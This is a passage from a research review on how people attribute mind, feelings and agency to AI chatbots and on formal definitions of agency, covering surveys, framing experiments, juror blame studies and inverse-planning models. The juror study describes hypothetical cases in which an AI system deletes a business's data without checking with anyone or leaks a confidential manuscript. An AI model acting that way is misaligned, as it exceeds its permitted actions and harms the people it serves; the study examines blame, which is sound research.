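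Another survey helps reconcile these figures. In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, asked 825 American adults and 582 AI researchers for the probability that AI systems already had subjective experience. The median answer was 5 percent among the adults and 1 percent among the researchers. At least half of each group therefore gave an answer above zero and would count as granting AI some consciousness by the standard of the 2024 result. But someone who answers 5 percent thinks AI is very unlikely to be conscious, and would presumably say no to a yes-or-no question.

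The comparison set may also explain why people rated ChatGPT no higher than a rock in Ladak and colleagues' survey, while most people in Colombatto and Fleming's gave it some chance of being conscious. As Shevlin describes it, Colombatto and Fleming asked about ChatGPT alone, so someone who thought it probably wasn't conscious but might be could give a low number. Ladak and colleagues asked how much an entity can feel, on a scale that participants also used for cats and humans, which gave them no obvious way to express that uncertainty.

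A broader question produces a higher figure than the 10 percent. Shevlin cites a survey of more than 3,000 people in 70 countries in which about a third said they had at some point believed their chatbot was conscious. This would include people who believed it only briefly. Answers also varied by culture, with Arabic speakers much more sceptical and southern Europeans more open to the idea.

These figures come from different questions, so none of them is the true share of people who think chatbots are conscious, and differences between them over time can't be read as a trend.

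### Exposure and presentation

*Attributing Mind to Large Language Models* (Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone, 2026) examines how exposure and individual differences affect the mental capacities people attribute to these models. In an experiment by Jacobs's group, summarised by Ladak and colleagues, participants rated ChatGPT higher on agency than on experience, and both ratings rose after they saw its replies to three short prompts. This suggests that people's views of chatbots are not firmly held, though participants may have guessed that the replies were supposed to impress them, which could account for some of the rise.

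Using a chatbot doesn't always change people's judgments of it more than reading a few of its replies does. This may be because experimenters can choose thoughtful or creative replies, while people choosing their own prompts often ask for something routine. Metzgar, a Princeton researcher, citing Colombatto and Fleming, reports that outside the laboratory, the more often people use ChatGPT, the more consciousness they attribute to it. This does not show that using it causes the belief, since people who already think ChatGPT is conscious may enjoy talking to it more.

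Exposure to language models can also change how people see themselves. *Large language models have divergent effects on self perceptions* reports that after reading a model's responses, participants rated their own agency and experience higher than before, but became less convinced that these qualities are uniquely human.

Loneliness is one of the proposed causes of anthropomorphism. In *Artificial minds and real beliefs*, a doctoral thesis based on 11 experiments, Jacobs finds that lonelier people attributed more experience to language models but not more agency, and that this depended on how much they had already used the models. This fits the idea that lonely people are looking for a companion.

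Chen and colleagues tested whether it matters how someone presents a language model. In November 2024 they randomly assigned 470 American adults without specialist knowledge to watch one of three videos or no video. The videos, each less than five minutes long, were based on Dennett's three stances. One explained how models produce text (the physical stance), another presented them as tools for particular tasks (the design stance), and the third presented them as companions with intentions of their own (the intentional stance).

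Ratings averaged over all 40 capacities were 2.76 in the companion group and 2.40 in the other three groups combined. The companion video raised cognitive ratings from 4.47 to 5.00 and emotional ratings from 1.62 to 2.15, but had no effect on ratings of bodily capacities such as feeling tired. The effect remained when the researchers left out the five capacities that the video mentioned, so although some participants may have just repeated what it told them, people also drew their own conclusions. The videos about machines and tools did not lower ratings to a comparable degree, perhaps because most participants already thought of language models as machines or tools.

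In August 2025, Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 604 new participants and ten of the capacities. The companion video had much the same effect. But overall ratings of cognitive capacities such as reasoning and remembering had fallen from 5.58 to 5.22 in nine months, even though the models had improved. The researchers suggest ratings may have fallen because people had become more familiar with the technology. The two samples were not strictly comparable, though, because the researchers had selected the first partly by participants' knowledge of AI and the second by how often they used language models.

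The second experiment also measured behaviour by having participants answer factual questions with the help of a fictional model called Theta. They chose the same answer as Theta about 75 percent of the time, whichever video they had seen. People can evidently come to see more of a mind in a language model without relying on it more.

Other attempts to change people's views have had mixed results. Stone varied whether a news story described language models in human or computational terms and found no effect. A news story's choice of metaphor may influence people less than several minutes of video. Banks and Li (2026), in *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability*, described a chatbot to 46 people as either having a mind or lacking one, then let them talk to it for 15 minutes. On a seven-point scale, ratings of experience rose by 0.11 in the group told that it had a mind and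 fell by 0.22 in the other. Ratings of agency rose in both groups, by 0.52 and 0.22 respectively. Neither difference between the groups was statistically significant, but an experiment this small could easily have missed an effect the size of Chen's. PsyPost's *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* describes an experiment in which people rated a chatbot higher on both agency and experience when the researchers had introduced it as a human.

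The computer in the 1994 politeness experiment avoided the word "I" so as not to sound like a person. Cohn, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models*, tested this choice with 1,530 American adults and a simulated language model that called itself either "I" or "the system". The wording made no consistent difference, but participants rated the model as more humanlike when it spoke its answers as well as displaying them.

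Participants aged 18 to 26 anthropomorphised the model less than any older group, and trusted it less. They may have been more sceptical because they grew up with such technology, which would fit the idea that social responses to machines fade with familiarity. But in Colombatto and Fleming's study, frequent users attributed more consciousness to ChatGPT, and Banks and Li cite research in which older people attribute less mind to AI. Familiarity alone is unlikely to explain all three findings.

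### From autonomy to feelings and back

People who learn that a machine sets its own goals may conclude that it also has feelings. In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026) tested such inferences in four experiments with 2,702 Americans. Participants read about Corion, a fictional assistant that performs calculations and searches for information.

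In the first experiment, half of the participants read that Corion acts independently. In their version, when a cool breeze lowers the temperature of the room, Corion switches itself on, gives up its calculations and decides to read about wind and heat instead. The other half read that Corion cannot turn itself on. As intended, the first group rated Corion as more autonomous, with an average of 74.74 out of 100 compared with 11.58 in the second group. Describing Corion as independent also raised ratings of its capacity to sense and feel by about 30 points, although neither version mentioned feelings.

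The second experiment described feelings instead. In one version the breeze gives Corion intense pleasure, and in the other Corion feels nothing. The description of pleasure raised ratings of autonomy by about 37 points, though it didn't mention autonomy.

In the last two experiments, every participant learned both whether Corion was autonomous and whether it could feel, and the inferences from one to the other became much weaker. In the fourth experiment, being told about feelings explained about 4 percent of the variation in perceived autonomy, and being told about autonomy explained about 2 percent of the variation in perceived feelings. The corresponding figures in the first two experiments work out to roughly 40 and 30 percent. People seem to infer agency and experience from each other mainly when they have to guess at one of them.

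Pauketat and colleagues conclude that describing an AI as having feelings affects people's reactions more than describing it as autonomous. The study design partly explains this result, because the measure of perceived mind included "having feelings", and participants had just read that the AI had them. Autonomy had a more consistent effect on fear, making people see AI as more harmful in all three experiments that varied it, while feelings did so in only one of three.

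### AI agents and blame

Researchers collected most of these ratings before many people had used AI agents that browse the web, send email and buy things for them. Dreksler and colleagues ran their survey in May 2024, Jacobs's experiments ended that year, Ladak and colleagues published in April 2025, and Chen and colleagues collected their last ratings in August 2025. The results give some reason to expect higher ratings for agents. Corion seemed to have more of a mind when it acted independently, and Ladak and colleagues found slightly more perceived agency in AgentGPT, a program that breaks a goal into subtasks and carries them out, than in ChatGPT. However, participants only read about these systems, and people who have used an agent and seen it make mistakes might rate it quite differently.

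In a study published in October 2026, Banks and Li asked 46 participants about AI in general before they talked with a chatbot. On a scale from 1 to 7, the averages were 4.24 for agency and 2.31 for experience. The agency score looks much higher than the scores from 2025, but it is weak evidence that people now see AI as more of an agent, because the questions followed the 2007 survey and so included capacities such as memory and communication.

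Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied blame by asking 199 Americans to each act as a juror in two of four cases in which an AI system was involved in accidental harm. The participants first learned American law's criteria for fault, including whether someone failed to take reasonable care and could have foreseen the harm. They then divided 100 percent of the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI system, its user and the system itself.

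Of the 190 participants whose answers passed a check, 69 (36 percent) gave the AI system some of the fault in at least one case. Participants faulted the system most often when it leaked a confidential manuscript (40 percent of judgements) or deleted a business's data (37 percent), and less often when a swindler used it to fake a kidnapping (16 percent) or when the case concerned a weight-loss plan (10 percent). People may be more willing to blame an AI system that does something nobody asked for than one that somebody uses as a tool. But the cases also differed in other ways, including whether the company had helped cause the harm.

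Some of the jurors might have used "the AI system" as another name for the company behind it. The next stage of the experiment bears on this, because Nguyen and colleagues told participants that an AI system cannot legally be at fault and asked them to divide the fault again. Three participants had started with identical answers about the manuscript, in percent:

| | Victim | Company | User | AI system |
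|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three at first | 10 | 40 | 35 | 15 |
| Participant A afterwards | 10 | 55 | 35 | – |
| Participant B afterwards | 12 | 47 | 41 | – |
| Participant C afterwards | 25 | 30 | 45 | – |

Participant A passed the AI system's whole share to the company, as one would expect from someone who had blamed the AI system but meant the company. But in 71 of the 97 judgements that had blamed the AI system, at least part of its share went to the victim or the user. Many of these people may have scaled up the other three shares in proportion, as participant B did. Even allowing for this, fault shifted from the company toward the victim or the user in 26 of 95 judgements, as it did for participant C. So at least some people seem to have blamed the AI system as a separate party. One juror gave it 65 percent of the fault because it had deleted the data "without checking with anyone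 first". Another gave it 35 percent but added that it could delete files only if the company's settings allowed it to.

At the end, participants rated the AI systems they used in daily life, answering the same questions about agency and experience that Ladak and colleagues had used. Those who saw more agency in AI hardly blamed it more (the correlation was 0.12, with a confidence interval that included zero). The agency questions were not very reliable, but correcting for this would raise the correlation only to about 0.15. A stronger objection is that participants rated the chatbots they knew, not the systems in the cases. Someone could think that a chatbot for drafting emails cannot plan and still blame another system for wiping a company's files.

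In the 2007 survey, by contrast, perceived agency correlated closely with deserved punishment. But that result came from comparing the characters, while the new one comes from comparing the people judging. Nearly everyone may hold an adult more responsible than a dog because an adult has more self-control, yet two people who disagree about how much self-control a chatbot has may still blame it equally.

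Blame was also nearly unrelated to perceived experience, with a correlation of 0.11. A strong relationship was unlikely because participants' ratings of experience varied too little, with 66 percent giving AI systems a zero for both pain and pleasure. Almost the same share of participants in Colombatto and Fleming's study had given ChatGPT some chance of being conscious. A person could consistently give both answers if they were sure that a chatbot feels no pain but not quite sure that it has no experiences at all.

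## Mathematical models of agency and of its attribution, 2009 to 2026

Cognitive scientists have written mathematical models of how people judge a thing's agency from its behaviour, a step that ratings alone do not show. The models calculate what an agent with a given goal would probably do, then work backwards from what the thing did. Computer scientists have used similar calculations to define what an agent is, so one can compare their definitions with people's judgements of the same cases.

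### From a path to a goal

*Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) presents the best-known model of the observer. It begins with how an agent plans a route to a goal on a grid. Until the agent reaches the goal, standing still or moving one square along a row or column has a cost of 1, and a diagonal step has a cost of √2. For each possible step, the model calculates the total cost *C* of reaching the goal if the agent starts that way. The agent takes the step with a probability proportional to exp(−*βC*), so it almost always follows the lowest-cost route when *β* is high and moves at random when *β* is zero.

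The observer reverses this plan with Bayes' rule:

*P*(goal | actions, surroundings) ∝ *P*(actions | goal, surroundings) × *P*(goal | surroundings)

In the model, a goal is more probable if it would have made the observed actions likely and if it was already probable beforehand. The model's three elements are those of the teleological stance. An earlier version, from Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2005), accounted qualitatively for several of infants' inferences.

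To test the 2009 model, the researchers showed 16 people films of a small circle moving through a maze with three possible goals, A, B and C. The film paused partway, and participants rated how likely each goal was. Some mazes had a solid wall, and others had a wall with a gap. When the circle went around a solid wall, participants thought A and B about equally likely, since this was the shortest way to both. When it took the same path around a wall with a gap, they thought B less likely, as the model predicts, because a circle heading for B would have gone through the gap.

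In a second experiment, another 16 people saw the whole path and judged which goal the circle was pursuing at an earlier point. In a third, 23 people saw one or more paths to a goal and judged which of two paths the circle would take from a new starting place. Baker and colleagues compared the average answers with the predictions of three versions of the model and of a rule that the goal is whatever the circle last moved toward. The table gives the correlations.

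| Task | One fixed goal | Goal can change | One stop allowed on the way | Latest move only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge the present goal | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Judge an earlier goal | 0.57 | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Predict a new path | −0.03 | 0.54 | 0.96 | 0.54 |

In the first experiment, the simple rule did nearly as well as the best version of the model, because the two make the same prediction on most paths. Their predictions differ when the latest step fits two goals equally but the earlier path favours one of them. In those cases, people took the earlier path into account, which the simple rule does not do.

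No single version of the model matched people's judgements best in all three experiments. Baker and colleagues point out that in each experiment, the best-matching version also best explained the paths participants had seen, so participants may have chosen the kind of goal to suit the evidence. This is plausible, but it also lets the theory fit a wider range of possible judgements. The correlations use judgements averaged over 16 to 23 people, so they are weak evidence about how any one person reasons. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) later extended the approach to what an agent believes and can see, and found that the full model predicted people's judgements better than simpler models based on features of the motion.

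### Effort and value

Someone who walks two miles for a coffee probably wants it more than someone who will only cross the room for one. The hypothesis that people reason this way about others is called the naive utility calculus, Jara-Ettinger's name, in *The Naïve Utility Calculus* (2016), for the principles behind everyday psychology. It holds that observers assume an agent chooses actions to maximise utility, which is the reward of the goal minus the cost of reaching it (*U* = *R* − *C*). Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues, in *I'd do anything for a cookie (but I won't do that)*, add that the calculation includes both what all agents share and what is particular to an individual.

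Unlike the principle of rational action, the calculus takes into account how much a goal is worth to the agent, so it can explain why an agent gives up. Suppose low, medium and high barriers take 1, 2 and 3 units of effort to jump. An agent that jumps the low barrier to reach a square but refuses the medium one must value the square at between 1 and 2 units. If it jumps the medium barrier to reach a triangle but refuses the high one, it must value the triangle at between 2 and 3. The calculus therefore predicts that the agent will choose the triangle when both are within easy reach.

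*Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions* (Liu, Ullman and colleagues, 2017) tested whether infants draw this conclusion. Infants watched an animated character accept and refuse jumps in this pattern. The character then stood on level ground between its two targets and went to one of them. The 24 infants looked for an average of 28.4 seconds when it chose the target it had made less effort to reach, and 21.8 seconds when it chose the other.

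A higher jump is also longer and faster, so infants might have responded to one of these features rather than to effort. Liu and colleagues therefore replaced the barriers with ramps of different steepness for another 24 infants, and with gaps of different widths for 32 more. Infants again looked longer when the character chose the less valued target (30.9 seconds against 27.1 with the ramps, and 23.1 against 17.5 with the gaps). The character had approached each target equally often, so infants could not have relied on the number of visits. Liu and colleagues conclude that infants have an abstract idea of cost. They also compared several computational models, and only the model with abstract costs and rewards accounted for all of these results and some earlier ones.

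Each of the three effects was modest, but together they are hard to attribute to chance. The experiments do not show whether infants think of cost as felt exertion or as physical force, or whether they would treat danger or difficult planning as costs too. They also do not show how infants decide that something is an agent. Before it jumped, the character turned to face its targets and made an appreciative "Mmmm!", so infants already had good reason to treat it as an agent.

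### Whether there is a goal at all

Baker and colleagues also did not model how people decide whether something is an agent. Their instructions described the circles as members of an intelligent alien species, so participants only had to work out each one's goal. The researchers proposed adding a higher level to the model, at which the observer would compare intentional action with other explanations of the movement, such as the motion of an inanimate object.

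To illustrate such a comparison, suppose an observer sees a circle repeatedly approach a target and initially thinks the circle is equally likely to be a goal-seeker or a random mover. A goal-seeker picks each route with a probability proportional to exp(−cost). A random mover has two routes, a jump and a straight line, and picks each half the time.

At first a barrier blocks the straight path to the target, so the goal-seeker always jumps. The goal-seeker is twice as likely to make each jump as the random mover, so after six jumps the odds are 2⁶, or 64 to 1, in favour of the goal-seeker.

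After the barrier disappears, a jump costs 7 and the straight path costs 4, so the goal-seeker jumps with probability exp(−7)/(exp(−7) + exp(−4)), or 0.047. The random mover still jumps half the time.

| What the circle does | Probability for goal-seeker | Probability for random mover | Odds for goal-seeker afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six necessary jumps | 1 each | 0.5 each | 64 to 1 |
| One needless jump | 0.047 | 0.5 | About 6 to 1 |
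| A second needless jump | 0.047 | 0.5 | About 0.6 to 1 |

If the circle makes one needless jump, goal pursuit loses most of its advantage over random movement as an explanation. After a second, random movement is the better explanation. This is one way to describe what surprised the infants in the barrier experiment, although nobody has shown that infants calculate odds.

The calculation also answers Premack and Premack's objection that a ball that jumps a little too high still obviously has a goal. Suppose a jump that just clears the barrier takes 7 units of effort and a slightly higher one takes 7.2. A goal-seeker choosing between the two takes the higher one 45 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a random mover, so the odds fall only from 64 to 58. A little wasted effort therefore hardly counts against a goal. The effect of greater waste depends on how careful an agent the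 observer has in mind. If *β* is 0.5 rather than 1, the odds after two needless jumps are still about 8.5 to 1 for the goal-seeker.

The result depends even more on which alternatives the observer considers. A thing that always jumps would also have jumped the barrier six times, so those jumps don't distinguish it from a goal-seeker. One needless jump then favours the habitual jumper by 21 to 1. An observer who hadn't considered a habitual jumper would be much too confident after the first six jumps that the thing was seeking a goal.

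Odds near 1 to 1 mean that the observer is unsure whether the circle is an agent, not that the circle is a poor example of one. Seeing a few more jumps may remove the doubt.

### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this kind of comparison into a definition of agency. They describe a device by how its outputs depend on its inputs, and an agent by what it tries to achieve. Any system fits both descriptions to some extent. An observer starts by treating the two as equally likely and updates their probabilities as the system acts. Whether a system counts as an agent therefore depends on the observer, including which descriptions the observer can use and how probable each seemed beforehand.

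They illustrate the idea with three of Dennett's examples. Physics predicts the curved path of a falling stone better than the idea that the stone wants to reach the ground, which would not explain the curve. A network that plays the board game Go is the opposite case, because a mechanical description would be a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win" is short. The thermostat is a borderline case, because "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the room at the set temperature" are about equally simple.

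Orseau and colleagues tested the definition by moving a triangle around a grid that contained walls and four balloons. They compared two descriptions of the triangle, one as a device that could respond only to its last move and the contents of the square in front of it, and the other as an agent that headed for one of the balloons with occasional mistakes. The odds in this table follow from the likelihoods they report.

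| What the triangle did | Odds |
|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | More than 200 million to 1 for a device |
| Went straight to a balloon | About 940 to 1 for an agent |
| Took 66 steps to a balloon when 36 would have done | Almost 100,000 to 1 for an agent |
| Headed for one balloon, then switched to another | About 700 trillion to 1 for an agent |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | About 12 to 1 for a device |

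The wandering path gave much higher odds in favor of an agent than the direct path because it was longer and the balloon was hard to reach, so it provided more evidence. The odds therefore do not measure how purposeful something is, since a clumsy agent can score higher than an efficient one if the observer watches it for longer.

The triangle that switched balloons counts as an agent only if the observer allows for changes of goal. If the observer assumes that the goal stays fixed, the odds favor a device by about a trillion to 1. Neither description fits the random path well, so it counts as a device only because that description fits less badly.

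In theory, an observer could also describe an agent as a device whose program contains a planner. Orseau and colleagues note that if the observer ignores computing time, redescribing any agent this way adds at most a fixed length to the program. Talking about goals therefore helps most when observers have limited time and computing power, as people do.

The definition is close to Dennett's intentional stance. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (jbkjr, 2021) summarizes Dennett as holding that there is no observer-independent fact about whether a system is an agent, but that how well the stance predicts the system for a given observer is an objective matter. In a comment on the post, the AI researcher Rohin Shah mostly agrees but objects that successful predictions so far do not explain why a system should keep behaving as if it had the attributed goal in new circumstances. Another commenter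 gives the example of a metal ball that someone moves with a hidden magnet. The ball's path may look purposeful, but nothing in the ball pursues a goal.

### Whether a system would adapt

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe reduces the flow of water as well as any valve, but it would not adapt if the pipe were wider. Kenton and colleagues criticise the 2018 definition because it depends only on what a system actually does, and so might class such a rock as an agent. They add that when a system makes only one simple choice, such as left or right, the description of its behaviour is already so short that mentioning a goal cannot shorten it.

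Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, and it ends up where it intended only 75 percent of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 0.70, so right is the better choice. If an experimenter puts the cheese on the left 90 percent of the time and the mouse has a chance to learn this, it should start going left. It should also go left if the cheese is still usually on the right but the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse usually slides the wrong way. A mouse that changes its choice in these cases is an agent by this definition.

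Further experiments can identify what the mouse wants. If it stops adjusting to changes in the ice when its chance of getting cheese no longer depends on where it ends up, it cared about its position only as a means of getting cheese. Kenton and colleagues give a procedure for using such experiments to identify the decisions and goals in a system. They prove that it gives the right answer under strong assumptions, including that every agent always makes the best available choice and can learn of every change the experimenter makes. People often don't make the best choice, and an experimenter could seldom meet the second condition outside a computer simulation. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) contains a related procedure for working out how causes operate in an agent's environment from the agent's choices under different interventions.

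Under this definition, a thermostat is not an agent on its own, because if someone rewired the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold. The thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent, because its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change. Similarly, a program that learned a skill by trial and error and no longer learns is usually not an agent on its own, but its training process is.

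*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel and colleagues, 2025) argues that, under any definition of agency, whether a system counts as an agent depends on a reference frame, a set of choices made before the judgment. These include which entity is being judged, where its boundary lies, and what counts as the source of an action. Two reasonable choices of causal variables can lead to different answers about whether there is an agent at all. The paper argues for this dependence in each of four properties that it considers essential to agency.

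Disagreement about what counts as an agent could then resemble disagreement about whether a seated train passenger is moving. Once two people agree to measure motion relative to the track, the answer is a matter of fact. But the comparison with physics does not show which frame to use for agency, and some frames may be much more useful than others.

### A pursuer, a plant and a vacuum cleaner

Orseau and colleagues suggested checking their definition against human judgement but did not do so themselves. The table applies their definition and the 2022 definition to three cases. The pursuer is a computer-controlled disc that deviates from the direct path to its target by up to 60 degrees, the plant is a seedling that bends toward a window, and the vacuum cleaner is a simple model that backs off and turns whenever it hits something.

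| Case | Orseau and colleagues | Kenton and colleagues | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy pursuer | Close to even in an open field | Not an agent without its programmer | Mostly miss the pursuit |
| Growing plant | Close to even | Not an agent alone, perhaps with its evolution | Divided |
| Simple vacuum cleaner | Device | Not an agent without its designers | Little agency, though they may call it "trying" |

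People miss the pursuer even though its path contains ample evidence. A disc moving at random is equally likely to head in any direction, while the pursuer always stays within 60 degrees either side of the direct line to its target, which is a third of the full circle. Each independent change of heading within this range favours pursuit by 3 to 1, so six of them favour it by 729 to 1. With five discs on the screen, there are 20 possible combinations of pursuer and target. If an observer starts with odds of 1 to 20 for the right one, the odds after six changes are about 36 to 1. Even at 90 degrees, where each change favours pursuit by 2 to 1, the evidence would soon add up.

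People seem to be mistaken here, and in Gao's game the mistake got them caught. The error is probably perceptual, since an observer watching several discs at once cannot keep track of every pair. *The Cognitive Architecture of Perceived Animacy* (Gao, Baker and colleagues, 2019) builds such limits into a Bayesian model. The model combines a quick search of the whole display for movements that look goal-directed with a slower process that selects candidates and infers their intentions. A model without limits on attention and memory describes what the evidence supports, which can differ a good deal from what people see.

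People may tolerate deviations better when they can see a reason for them. In a conference abstract, Tang, Xu and colleagues give the example of a leashed dog that moves erratically as it chases a cat but still looks animate. They argue that earlier findings on the harmful effect of deviations are special cases of a broader theory. Inverse planning can explain the dog's movement by treating the leash as part of the surroundings, since a path that looks wasteful in an open field may be the best one a leashed dog can take.

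Noticing the pursuit does not show whether the disc is an agent in Orseau and colleagues' sense. In an open field, a device following the rule "turn roughly toward the target" would take almost the same path as an agent trying to catch the target. The triangle in their study avoided this problem because, when modelled as a device, it could respond only to the square in front of it. An obstacle would provide better evidence, because the device would get stuck against a wall while an agent would go around it.

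Most people would say that the disc is chasing its target whether or not it could get around a wall. This is reasonable, since a thing can pursue a goal through a simple mechanism, as a thermostat does. Under the 2018 definition, "agent" and "device" are rival descriptions because the definition depends on which is more useful to an observer. A system may still have a goal when "device" is the more useful description.

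The plant raises the same difficulty, because "grow faster on the shaded side" and "get more light" are about equally simple. To apply the 2022 definition, an experimenter would change the effect of bending, for example by dimming the lamp whenever the seedling leans toward it. The seedling would presumably keep leaning, and so fail the test. But if leaning toward light had always harmed plants, natural selection would have favoured those that did not lean. The seedling together with its evolutionary history could therefore count as an agent, by the same reasoning that counts the thermostat and its designers as one. *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017) uses a deliberately weak definition, based on perception, action and goals, under which the seedling is an agent, as are bacteria and all other living organisms.

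Human judgement cannot decide between these answers, since American students and Ngöbe adults disagree about what plants can do. But the influence of speed on these judgements does look like a source of error. The formal models count steps rather than seconds, so a shoot that takes two days to bend provides the same evidence as one that makes the same movements in two seconds. People find faster objects more animate, and a plant that seems to do nothing on a windowsill can seem to reach for the light in a speeded-up film. Speed has no bearing on whether growth is directed at an end, so people who judge by what they can see will tend to overlook goals pursued slowly.

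The definitions and people's judgments nearly agree about the simple vacuum cleaner. The rule "back off and turn" explains each of its moves, including its repeated collisions with the chair leg, which a machine trying to reach the other side of the chair should have avoided. Orseau and colleagues reached a similar conclusion when their triangle turned at every wall. They remark that any impression that it wants to avoid walls fades once one knows the rule. Ladak and colleagues' participants also saw little agency in the Roomba.

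The definitions can give different results for a more capable vacuum cleaner that maps the room, plans a route and finds its way back to the charger from anywhere. A list of reactions covering every room would be very long, while "it is going back to charge" is short, so Orseau and colleagues' comparison favours describing the machine as an agent. Kenton and colleagues' test may not count it as one. If someone moves a chair, the machine takes a new route, but only by applying the same programmed method to new information. If someone swaps the wiring of its wheels so that it turns right when it tries to turn left, it will fail the test unless it can notice the change and correct for it.

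Infants who looked for efficient detours would probably attribute a goal to this machine, and so would most adults. Refusing to call it an agent because it cannot cope with swapped wheels seems too strict for the everyday concept, since an animal acting on a fixed instinct might fail a similar test. Kenton and colleagues, who have a different purpose, argue that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. That helps explain why the machine heads for its charger, but someone watching it is judging the machine, not the company that designed it.

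Its two verdicts are compatible if they apply to different boundaries, as Abel and colleagues' work implies. People usually draw the boundary around the object in front of them, though one of Nguyen and colleagues' jurors also considered the company's settings.

Computer scientists have also proposed grading such machines instead of classing them as agents or non-agents. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) treats "agenticness" as a spectrum and traces the idea to Wooldridge and Jennings, who in 1995 distinguished a weak notion of agency from a stronger one. The weak notion requires a system to act autonomously, interact with other agents, respond promptly to its surroundings and pursue goals on its own initiative. The stronger one adds human-like properties such as belief and obligation. The mapping vacuum cleaner has most of the weak properties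 and few of the strong ones, which would put it somewhere in the middle of the spectrum, but only if the separate properties are averaged.

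## Whether a concept organised by typicality can be defined exactly

If agency comes in degrees, looking for an exact definition of it may seem misguided. The argument against looking has four steps:

1. People sort things into agents and non-agents by how much they resemble good examples, such as a human adult.
2. A concept that works this way has no necessary and sufficient conditions, meaning no set of conditions that all its members meet and nothing else does.
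3. A formal definition has to state such conditions.
4. So any formal definition of agency will fail.

Similar reasoning has led some people to doubt much of philosophy. *Concepts Don’t Work That Way*, a post in a series on rationality and philosophy, opens with George Lakoff and Mark Johnson's claim that findings about the mind are inconsistent with central parts of analytic philosophy.

The evidence for the first step is weak, since no published study appears to have collected typicality ratings for agents. Even if the first step is true, the second does not follow.

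### Better and worse even numbers

Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman (1983), in *What some concepts might not be*, tested whether typicality shows that a concept lacks a definition. If it does, concepts with well-known definitions should not have better and worse examples. They used four everyday categories from earlier studies (fruit, vegetable, sport and vehicle) and four that seem to have definitions (odd number, even number, female and plane geometry figure).

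In the first experiment, people rated how good an example of its category each item was, as in Rosch's studies. They rated some items higher than others in both kinds of category. For example, they rated some odd numbers as better examples than others, and 8 as a better even number than 34. In the second experiment, people took less time to confirm that 8 is an even number than to confirm that 34 is.

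The third experiment asked new participants whether membership in each category is a matter of degree, then gave them the rating task. Laurence and Margolis (1999), in *Concepts and Cognitive Science*, report that all the participants called "even number" all-or-nothing but still tended to rate 8 above 34. Many said that fruit is all-or-nothing too. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that typicality experiments reveal little about a concept's structure, because they give the same results for concepts that must be structured differently.

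Laurence and Margolis think this conclusion may be too strong. The ratings could reflect a real prototype in people's minds, made up of the usual signs that something belongs to a category rather than what makes it belong. For example, many people picture a grandmother as an old woman with grey hair who likes to bake. Whether or not Whoopi Goldberg fits that picture, anyone who knows the word can see that she is a grandmother because her child has children. People may go by the signs when they are in a hurry and use the definition when they have time to think.

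Some people seem to judge by typical features even when they can state the definition. *The difficulties of executing simple algorithms* (2013) reports that some educated adults classify 798 as odd, and that adults often deny that a triangle with three unequal sides is a triangle, even without time pressure. A sizeable minority also believe that 400 is more even than 798, which conflicts with the unanimous answers reported in 1983. The definition of an even number still works in mathematics, where 798 is even, although it does not describe how everyone sorts numbers. A definition of agency might likewise be useful without describing how people sort agents.

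### Whether "agent" has a definition to find

A concept can have both typical examples and an exact definition, as "even number" does, but this does not show that "agent" has one. Anyone who has learned arithmetic can define an even number, whereas no definition of agency is generally accepted. Attempts to define other concepts give little reason for optimism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers traditionally defined knowledge as justified true belief until Edmund Gettier challenged this in 1963, and despite dozens of papers since, they still do not agree on a replacement.

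This poor record is a better reason for doubt than typicality is, but it leaves several possibilities open. People once identified smallpox by symptoms such as fever and a rash. Some cases were more typical than others, but whether a patient had the disease depended on a cause that nobody could yet name. If agency is like smallpox, efficient detours and self-control are symptoms, and researchers may one day discover their cause. Some everyday reactions fit this picture. For instance, someone who learns that a hidden magnet is moving a ball will probably stop calling the ball an agent.

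"Agent" might instead resemble "black cat", another of Laurence and Margolis's examples. Being a cat and being black are necessary and sufficient for being a black cat, but some cats are such a dark grey that it is hard to say whether they qualify. The definition has an unclear boundary because the word "black" does. "Something that acts toward goals of its own" may be a similar definition of "agent", since it can be unclear what counts as a goal and what makes a goal the thing's own.

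Agents may also have neither a hidden cause nor a defining feature in common, but this would not rule out an exact definition. Rosch and Mervis, in a passage that Laurence and Margolis quote, concluded that formal criteria are "neither a logical nor psychological necessity". People can therefore manage without such criteria, but someone could still supply them.

One way to define such a concept exactly is to turn resemblance into a formula. Laurence and Margolis illustrate a measure by the psychologist Amos Tversky with six features common among birds: flying, singing, laying eggs, being small, nesting in trees and eating insects. If all features have equal weight, a thing gains one point for each listed feature it has, and loses one for each it lacks and one for each extra feature of its own. A robin has all six and scores 6, while a chicken has only one, laying eggs, and scores 1 − 5 =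 −4.

A rule that everything above a certain score is a bird would be exact but wrong. An insect-eating bat shares three of the features, because it flies, is small and eats insects, but it lacks the other three, so it scores 0. Subtracting two points for its fur and milk lowers its score to −2, but any cut-off low enough to include the chicken would still include the bat.

### Agency as a cluster of traits

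The AI researcher Richard Ngo thinks looking for one fundamental property behind agency is a mistake. There is no formal definition of a table or of democracy, and Ngo doesn't expect one for agency either. The alternative is to treat agency as a loose cluster of traits, work out which traits are most useful to include and how they interact, and then analyse each one in the same way.

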